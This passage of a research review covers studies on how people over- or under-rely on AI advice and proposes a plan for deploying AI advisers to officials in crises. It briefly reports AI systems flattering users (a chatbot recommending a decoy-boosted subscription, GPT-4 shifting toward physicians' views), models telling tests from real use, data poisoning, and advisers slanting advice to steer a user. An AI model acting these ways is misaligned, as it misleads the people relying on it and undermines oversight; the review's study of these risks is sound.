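The chatbot that gave advice reduced three biases and tripled the fourth. In the subscription scenario, it could identify the useless option as a trick to sell the expensive subscription and still recommend that subscription. Participants apparently followed its advice whether it was good or bad.

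The chatbot that asked questions did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, but it made answers more consistent across two versions of a moral dilemma. Neither chatbot had a detectable effect on two later questions that participants answered without AI, so there was no sign that participants had learned to avoid the biases themselves.

All of these results are uncertain because many people who had to use a chatbot dropped out. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who got advice and 65% of those who got questions. The Behavioural Insights Team calculates that, under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

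### Outcome feedback, workload and local testing

People who learn how their decisions turned out should be better able to judge when to trust an adviser. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins said they came to trust the sepsis system by watching how it performed on patients they knew. Bail judges can't learn how the people they detained would have behaved. But these settings differ in many other ways, so the link between feedback and calibration is only an association.

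People can rely too much on a system even when they know it makes mistakes. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task. Half had an aid that announced events on the instruments, and they knew that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always right. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

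These students underestimated the aid. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. It raised their correct responses from about 84 out of 100 to 89. They needed to know when to check the instruments, and feedback about the aid's average accuracy would probably have made them trust it more without helping them spot its mistakes.

The evidence on workload is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimating from pathology images moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's, and relied on it more under time pressure. In the maze experiment, over-reliance grew as the mazes got larger. But interruptions and complexity had no significant effect on the medical students, and the number of patients did not affect whether clinicians in the New York clinics accepted reminders. Less time pressure probably reduces over-reliance when people would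 use the extra time to check the advice.

The sepsis scores showed that local testing matters for accuracy, but it is less clear whether testing improves reliance. Like the West Point cadets, an official who hears that a system passed its tests may follow it more often, whether or not the tests were good.

### Training in AI and skill at the task

Two findings about training seem to conflict. Planted errors still hurt the performance of the physicians in Pakistan after AI training, but West Point cadets resisted wrong AI advice better than the public did, without any special training for the experiment.

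The simplest explanation is that neither study isolated the effect of training. The first included no untrained physicians, and the cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their military training.

Skill at the task may also protect people better than knowledge of AI does. The cadets were better than the public at identifying aircraft, and the most experienced radiologists were the least swayed by wrong mammogram ratings, but both findings are only associations.

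Experts may simply discount advice of any kind. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an experiment in which 70 national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 lay people did. The professionals heavily discounted all the advice they received, which protects against wrong advice but also reduces the benefit of good advice. This explanation doesn't fully fit the cadets, because they paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was.

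Errors may also be harder to spot in a chatbot's paragraph than in a one-word identification of an aircraft, because the paragraph gives reasons. Neither study tested this. Some data exist on skill and on discounting, but none come from an experiment that randomly assigned people to training.

Training might work better if it taught people what they know that the software doesn't. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) describes research by Grimon and Mills on child-protection workers who made better decisions with an AI tool. The workers knew that the tool used only the family's background and that they alone had the details of the call. Their managers also encouraged them to consult it in team meetings, so it isn't clear how much the training contributed.

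### Accountability for the result or the process

An agency can judge officials by whether their decisions turned out well or by how they reached them. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, Sluga asks which approach leads to more accurate judgements in general. The experiments on AI advice below don't compare the two directly.

Rewarding good results seems to reduce over-reliance. In another maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 students who did a simulated combat task with a decision aid. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more mistakes than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but accountability eliminated the difference.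 *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a trial that runs until December 2027, addresses a larger question of the same kind.

A sensible decision can still turn out badly, and a minister who expects to be judged on one bad result may choose whichever option is easiest to defend. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, note the related worry that officials will follow an algorithm because they fear punishment if they don't.

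### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors have some reason for a similar fear. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient then came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeated the experiment with US lay people and German physicians and found similar results. Both groups judged the physician more favourably for following advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, accepting or rejecting the advice made no significant difference to their judgments.

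A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to follow conventional advice, even for the unusual patient whom it doesn't suit.

Jurors are also harsher on a doctor who misses something the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 people. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% held a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered the 72.9% to 48.8%.

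This gives hospitals a legal reason to publish a system's positive predictive value, because a doctor who can show that its warnings are often wrong has less need to act on every one.

Jurors also seem to give credit for a careful process. In a later experiment, they were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once instead of twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes longer but should lower the risk of liability.

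These experiments measured opinions about doctors, but none measured whether those opinions change how doctors use AI. Real cases are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The review recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Requiring a reason for both choices avoids making either one the safe default.

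### Rejecting advice to look competent

People may also reject good advice because they want to seem able to manage without it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers to categorize images. The freelancers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. An HR specialist's evaluation helped determine who would be invited back for better-paid work. The specialist saw only accuracy for some freelancers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

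Freelancers switched in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, or about six extra mistakes for every ten switches they avoided. They did not get better at choosing when to switch. All of them knew that the specialist was supposed to consider only how accurate they would be with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist knew about their good work record didn't help.

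Their fear was realistic. When Almog rehired some of them to evaluate each other, they penalized three additional switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on their chosen partner's accuracy. They seem to have worried most about appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. In Almog's other experiment, 220 people used the AI less and made more mistakes when they knew a researcher would review their AI use on a video call, although the review did not affect their pay.

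Reputation had a different effect on bail judges. Just before an election, they were more likely to follow advice to detain people. This may be because the HR specialist could see who had relied on AI, whereas voters are more likely to notice a crime by someone a judge released. Almog also cites Albright's evidence that a recommendation may protect a judge's reputation when a decision goes visibly wrong. So whether reputation leads to over-reliance or under-reliance may depend on what other people can see.

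If an agency tracks how often its officials follow an AI, they might follow it less, even when it is right. Reviewers could instead judge each decision by the information available at the time, but none of these experiments tested whether that would remove the stigma of following the AI.

### The factors ranked by strength of evidence

Randomized experiments count for more in the ranking, especially those with people doing real work. "Association only" means the evidence compares groups or settings that also differed in other ways.

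| Factor, from strongest evidence to weakest | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, more precise warnings | May increase it | Reduces it | Randomized trial in nine intensive care units, plus hospital records |
| Evaluators who can see AI use | May reduce it | Increases it | Two randomized experiments with paid image labellers |
| Mistakes that are easy to see | Reduces it | May reduce it | Several randomized experiments, all with mazes |
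| Judging before seeing the advice | Reduces it | Probably increases it | Randomized experiments with mixed effects on accuracy |
| Ratings of how doubtful each answer is | Reduces it if the ratings are good | May reduce it | One favourable randomized trial and one with no clear effect |
| Rewards or accountability for results | Reduces it | Unknown | Two small randomized experiments |
| Fear of liability | May increase it | May reduce it | Randomized experiments on jurors' opinions, not doctors' behaviour |
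| Prompts to reflect | No clear effect | No clear effect | One randomized experiment with uneven drop-out |
| Lower workload | May reduce it | Unclear | Mixed |
| Skill at the task | Probably reduces it | May increase it | Association only |
| Outcome feedback | Unknown | May reduce it | Association only |
| Training in AI | Unknown | Unknown | Association only |
| Local testing | Unknown | May reduce it | Association only for reliance, strong for accuracy |

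Several of these factors mainly change how often people follow advice, so they may reduce how often people accept wrong advice but risk making them reject more right advice, or the reverse. Mistakes that users can see and ratings that reliably flag doubtful answers are more promising because they help people tell right advice from wrong. Outcome feedback might do the same, but it ranks low because the evidence doesn't separate its effect from the other differences between the settings.

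## Deploying an AI adviser to officials in a crisis

Evidence from hospitals helps predict how officials will use AI advice only where their situation resembles a clinician's. Clinicians make similar decisions repeatedly, often learn how the patient fared, and can check advice against the patient. They share the hospital's aim in installing the system, and one clinician usually decides. Whether officials are in the same position depends on what has gone wrong. SAPEA (2025), a consortium of European science academies that advises the European Commission, distinguishes emergencies from crises. Emergencies happen regularly enough for professionals to prepare for them, while a crisis threatens a society's basic functioning and demands action under deep uncertainty. A river flood is usually an emergency, and a new virus is a crisis.

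### Repeated decisions and known outcomes

Officials who handle floods, wildfires and droughts face similar decisions repeatedly. SAPEA concludes that AI does best at the standardized, data-heavy parts of this work, such as early warning and assessing damage from satellite images. An agency can measure how its staff use such advice, much as a hospital can with drug alerts.

In a crisis, the official and the software may both lack a similar case to learn from, and events can create that gap within hours. When the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that one answered "That didn't happen". Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, identifies that chatbot as ChatGPT and says Perplexity also failed, while Claude and Google's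 chatbot did not. The two that failed presumably relied on old training data. Better searching can fix that, but it can't find similar past cases when an event is the first of its kind.

Officials can check some predictions afterwards, such as whether a river will flood, but others have no clear answer even then. SAPEA describes two methods of ranking the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability, using the same data. Many communes rated most vulnerable by one method were rated least vulnerable by the other. Nobody can measure vulnerability directly, so an official who sent aid according to either ranking might never learn whether it was the right one. Officials' own decisions can also keep them from learning whether a prediction was right, as happens with bail judges. If a government bans gatherings and infections fall, nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban.

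### Checking advice when someone may be lying

A nurse who doubts a sepsis warning can look at the patient, but an official in a national operations room has only reports to go on. In a conflict, an enemy may have faked some of them. SAPEA mentions disinformation campaigns and false GPS signals that mislead drones, and says human analysts may be better than AI at noticing when a report needs further checking.

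Doctors sometimes slant what they enter to get a scan approved, but they don't want to harm the patient. An enemy will look for the false input that does the most harm. It may also corrupt the data a model learns from, which the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) calls data poisoning and lists as a security risk. Checking the adviser's output then helps only if the official uses a source the enemy hasn't reached. If an official compares the adviser's report of a troop movement with a social media post, the enemy may have faked both.

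### Disputed goals

Hospitals install sepsis warnings to save patients, and doctors share that aim, but officials in a crisis often disagree about what they want to achieve. Closing schools, for example, protects some people and harms others, and SAPEA advises against leaving such trade-offs to AI. An AI adviser can still estimate each option's effects, but people have to decide how much each effect matters.

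A more accurate adviser doesn't help if the person using it has chosen a bad goal, because it carries out that goal more thoroughly. In 2025, two staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, gave ChatGPT descriptions of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DOGE adopted the answers and cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reports that a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. The government tried to distance itself from the chatbot, but the court treated the answers as the government's own because the staff had chosen the tool and written the question.

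The people who run an adviser may also want to steer its user. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) work out what an adviser should recommend if the user might also consult a personal AI. Suppose an agency wants a mayor to order 100 buses, the mayor's own chatbot will suggest 60, and the mayor will average the advice received. If the mayor always asks the chatbot, the agency can get its 100 by recommending 140. If the mayor asks it half the time, the agency's best recommendation is 108, and the mayor orders 108 without the chatbot or 84 with it. An adviser can have a good reason to slant its advice this way. In an experiment with 69 people playing a city manager, a simple version of the slant made final forecasts more accurate on average. But a mayor will misunderstand both numbers if they treat them as honest, separate estimates.

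### Decisions that many people share

Officials rarely make crisis decisions alone. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an official of the International Association of Emergency Managers, told *Newsweek* that US emergency organizations often work in silos, which keeps them from forming a complete picture. *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026) describes companies that sell tools to combine the information. Campbell et al. (2026) point out that the person who makes the final decision may be an elected leader with no training in public health or crisis response.

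Trials with single users can't show what happens when an analyst trusts the adviser, an official trusts the analyst and a minister hears only the conclusion. On the USS *Vincennes*, an officer relayed false reports that an aircraft was descending, although his own console could have shown its true altitude. Hospital findings therefore apply fairly well to a duty officer who handles flood warnings every week, but much less well to a cabinet facing a new virus.

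### When the official and the adviser disagree

Suppose an official has to judge whether a levee will fail tonight. On past questions of this kind the official was right 70% of the time and the adviser 85%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. On a yes-or-no question they disagree only when exactly one of them is right:

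- The adviser is right and the official wrong in 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5% of cases.
- The official is right and the adviser wrong in 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5% of cases.

The official and the adviser disagree in 36% of cases, and the adviser is right in about 71% of those (25.5/36). An official with no other relevant information should follow the adviser.

Suppose the crisis is unfamiliar and the adviser's accuracy drops to 60%, while the official's stays at 70%. Only the adviser is then right in 18% of cases, and only the official in 28%. The adviser is therefore right in about 39% of disagreements, so the official's judgement should prevail.

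The official may not know whether the crisis is the familiar or the unfamiliar kind. With these numbers, following the adviser is still the better choice unless the official thought, before seeing its answer, that the crisis was at least 60% likely to be unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity can also make officials less accurate. If the official's accuracy fell to 55%, they should still follow an adviser that was 60% accurate. So novelty alone is not enough reason to overrule the adviser, since the choice depends on which of the two is now more accurate.

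In practice the official and the adviser will share some errors, because both may rely on the same faulty river gauge. Suppose they are both wrong in 10% of cases, instead of the 4.5% that independence implies:

| Official right 70%, adviser right 85% | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 36% | 25% |
| Adviser is right when they disagree | 71% | 80% |
| Both are right when they agree | 93% | 87% |

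When an official and an AI adviser disagree on a yes-or-no question, the one that is more accurate overall should prevail, because it is right in more of the disagreements, however much their errors overlap. But correlated errors make agreement less reassuring. In the unfamiliar crisis, if both were wrong in 24% of cases, the answers they agreed on would be right 69% of the time, no better than the official alone.

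People tend to overlook the overlap between an adviser's evidence and their own, and so count the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, an adviser that adds little to what a person already knows can lead that person to make worse decisions than they would alone, even if its advice is informative. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that agencies should prefer an adviser that uses sources their officials haven't seen.

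### Governments that use the same model

Suppose five governments consult five independent advisers, each right 85% of the time. The chance that all five get wrong advice is 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. If they all get the same answer from one model that is also right 85% of the time, the chance is 15%, or about 1 in 7. Each government's advice is as accurate as before, but none of them is warned by another that reached a different conclusion.

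Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

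Forecasts show a similar pattern. *n* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies are then worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2.

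*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The 0.77 probably overstates how much bias the models share, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and officials may be easier to sway than practised forecasters.

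If governments share a model, an enemy could also mislead all of them with one false report. Allied governments could agree that at least one of them will assess each crisis without AI and report its view even if the others disagree. The captain of the *Sides* had an independent and correct view of the Iranian airliner but did not share it.

### A deployment plan

Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) lists what emergency managers need before they can use AI safely: guidance they trust, training, help with procurement, and tools that fit how they work. The plan below adds steps that follow from the cases. The times are rough estimates for a single agency, except for the six months for the silent trial.

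| Step | Case behind it | Time before or after a crisis | Time during a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trials on past and live events | Mass General Brigham ran its sepsis model for almost six months before clinicians saw a score | 6 to 12 months | None |
| Few, ranked warnings | Dutch intensive care units warned only about high-risk drug pairs | A few days to set thresholds, then regular reviews | Saves time |
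| A recorded prior judgement | Kidney specialists answered before they saw GPT-5's suggestion | None | 1 to 2 minutes per decision |
| Independently sourced inputs | Laboratory records in Boston exposed false blood-test entries | Months to connect the data | 5 to 30 minutes if someone has to telephone |
| Drills with planted errors | Trained physicians in Pakistan did worse when the advice contained errors | Half a day every three months | None |
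| A named person who must respond | Clinicians evaluated 89% of sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins | A day of training and a rota | 2 to 10 minutes per warning |
| Review of accepted and rejected advice | Reviewers in Seoul found that physicians had overridden the wrong alerts | About an hour per case for each reviewer | 1 minute to record a reason |
| A way to work without the system | Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI after they had got used to it | One drill in four | None unless the system fails |

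**Silent trials.** Past events are convenient for testing, but a language model may have been trained on accounts of how they ended. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions because their answers were probably in the models' training data. Live events avoid this problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Live trials may make this harder, because the model receives the same data in the same format as it would in real use. ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach* likewise recommends supervised testing before full deployment. If the supplier later replaces the model, the trial provides little evidence about the new one, so the agency should repeat it after major updates.

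The agency should rank warnings and set the threshold for issuing them according to how many its staff can handle. An officer who has two hours a day for warnings and spends ten minutes on each can examine 12. The threshold has to work on a stormy day, because one that produces 12 warnings in a quiet week may produce hundreds when every river is rising.

Officials can record their judgement before seeing the AI's advice in two sentences, one giving their answer and rough confidence, the other their main reason. Staff should keep this record from the adviser until it has answered, so that it can't shift its answer towards the official's view, as GPT-4 did with physicians.

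Data such as river levels or laboratory results should go directly to the AI adviser, not through someone who wants a particular answer. The agency should also withhold one good source from the adviser so that officials can use that source to check its advice. New data connections can be slow to build. Daftari reports that FEMA, the US disaster agency, expected to need 24 to 36 months to rebuild parts of its crisis management system, and moved the system to a supplier's cloud service instead.

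Drill organizers should plant false warnings and leave out some real ones. They should also include correct but surprising advice, or staff may learn to reject anything odd. SAPEA notes that the makers and users of crisis tools do not consistently test human oversight under stress. None of the studies described here shows that drills improve calibration, but drills do measure it. A precise measurement needs many planted errors, because if officials catch 10 of 20, their true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

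The UK toolkit recommends that an identifiable AI governance officer lead the team that manages a system's risks. An agency also needs a named person on duty to answer the system's warnings at any hour, which is a separate job. That person should have to act on each warning, reject it or pass it to a named colleague within a set time. Sepsis response teams do something similar for ward doctors.

Reviewers should later sample accepted advice as well as rejected advice, and judge each decision by what the official could have known at the time. They should not rank staff by how often they follow the adviser, because such rankings could discourage people from taking good advice.

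The toolkit calls a clear response plan an "important but often overlooked option". For an AI adviser, that means being ready to work without it. Officials need current telephone lists, maps and data that people can use unaided, and staff who have recently practised using them.

The toolkit's method of ranking risks is less suited to crises. It scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiplies the two scores. A catastrophic failure with a less than 5% chance of happening therefore scores 5, the same as a negligible problem that is almost certain to happen. Departments may add weights, and a department that plans for crises should give catastrophic failures a much larger weight.

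### Whether there is time to check

By the estimates in the table, recording a view, answering a warning and logging a reason take 4 to 13 minutes in total. Most of the remaining work happens before or after the crisis. The timing matters because an official with a levee about to fail may object that the whole process is too slow.

Whether to check further depends on the cost of delay. Let *g* be how much a check raises the chance of a right decision, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *D* the cost of waiting. The check is worthwhile when

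*g* × *L* > *D*

When the official and the adviser disagree about the levee, the adviser is right 71% of the time. If calling the crew on the levee would raise the chance of a right decision to 90%, the call is worth making as long as the delay would do less than 19% of the harm of a wrong decision. If an evacuation takes four hours, a 20-minute call does almost no harm when the water is six hours away, but could leave people stranded when it is four hours away. The official can often avoid the choice by sending buses to the town while a colleague makes the call.

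The objection is correct when an official has only seconds, as with an incoming missile. People then have to decide in advance what the system may do by itself and when it must stop. Patriot crews made a decision of this kind when they defaulted to automatic settings, but the software was not accurate enough to justify it. SAPEA reads the EU's AI Act as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in high-risk uses such as dispatching ambulances, even when time is short. The Act exempts military and national security systems, which often have the least time to act.

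### When the adviser is better than the official

If an AI adviser is right more often than the official, it is fair to ask why the official should have the final say. Results from several trials support letting AI decide. GPT-4 alone did better than physicians who could consult it, and GPT-5 alone did better than kidney specialists who saw its suggestions. Even in the trial where physicians used AI best, they did no better than the AI alone. Nine in ten bail judges did worse than a crude score. In the model by Amin and colleagues, if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone eventually makes the best decisions.

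*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a middle position, that people should weigh an AI's output with all their other evidence and not let it replace their judgement. That is right in principle, because an official may have information the AI lacks. But most of the bail judges also had other evidence, and weighing it made their decisions worse.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which nobody has to weigh advice. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Using ten existing datasets about skin cancer, faked videos, rearrest and other subjects, Berger and colleagues estimated that this method would have been more accurate than giving people AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points on average. People who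 disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the tiebreaker sided with the correct AI 71% of the time.

The method does 11.9 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI is wrong, because the tiebreaker often makes the same mistake, and 10.4 points better when the AI is right. If those figures held elsewhere, the method would beat ordinary advice as long as the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

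For the levee, with independent errors and a second official as good as the first, the method works like a majority vote of three:

| Who decides | Familiar crisis | Unfamiliar crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 70% | 70% |
| Adviser alone | 85% | 60% |
| Official and adviser, with a second official to break ties | 85% | 74% |

The vote does almost as well as the adviser alone when the adviser is at its best, and 14 points better when the crisis is unfamiliar. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because two officials who attended the same briefing will share some mistakes. The method needs a second official in 36% of familiar cases and 46% of unfamiliar ones, within the range of 22% to 49% in the ten datasets. Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given separately, so their results can't show how a real team would behave under pressure.

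### Proof of superiority in a new crisis

Officials can't tell whether to defer to an AI adviser in an unfamiliar crisis from its record on familiar problems. Its strength in other fields isn't enough either, because Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities in early 2026 as "jagged", with leading systems failing at some tasks that seem simple. Weather forecasting provides the best example of how to test an adviser on unfamiliar problems, because a record-breaking day is by definition outside local experience and anyone can later check the forecast against what happened.

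Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four AI systems with a leading physics-based one on days in 2022 that broke local weather records for 1979 to 2021. None of the AI systems had been trained on data from 2022. They forecast record heat and cold better than the physics-based system at almost every lead time and margin beyond the record. As the margin grew, their advantage increased for heat but shrank for wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about heat. SAPEA had expected traditional models to cope better with events unlike the past, so these results are good evidence that AI can still outperform them on such events.

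Which forecasting model looks better can depend on how forecasts are scored. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models that each give a single forecast with a physics-based model. The physics-based model tended to do better when only the extremes that occurred were scored, but the AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. A forecaster who predicted disaster every day would never miss one, and scoring only the disasters that occurred would hide the false alarms. Public inquiries that study only the crises that happened also overlook false alarms.

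A convincing case for deferring to an adviser in a new kind of crisis would therefore need:

- answers recorded before anyone knew the outcome, on events outside the training data;
- a score that counts false alarms as well as misses;
- a comparison with the best available team, since beating the average official is easier;
- an advantage that holds up as events become less familiar;
- some tests in which a hostile team feeds the adviser false data.

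By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 120 independent yes-or-no questions to distinguish an AI adviser that is right 85% of the time from an official who is right 70% of the time. A government can't collect that many before its first decisions about a new virus, but it can score the adviser's short-range predictions as the crisis unfolds, such as next week's hospital admissions in each region. If those predictions are accurate, they would justify deferring more to the adviser on hospital capacity. They would justify a much smaller increase in deference on whether to close schools, because that decision also depends on how people will behave and what the government values.

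If an adviser has passed such tests, officials should follow its advice unless they can point to specific information it lacked. A child-welfare screener can do this when a score contradicts what the caller has just described. If the adviser hasn't passed, it is safer for the official and the adviser to make separate judgements, with a second official to break ties, than for the official to defer to the adviser.
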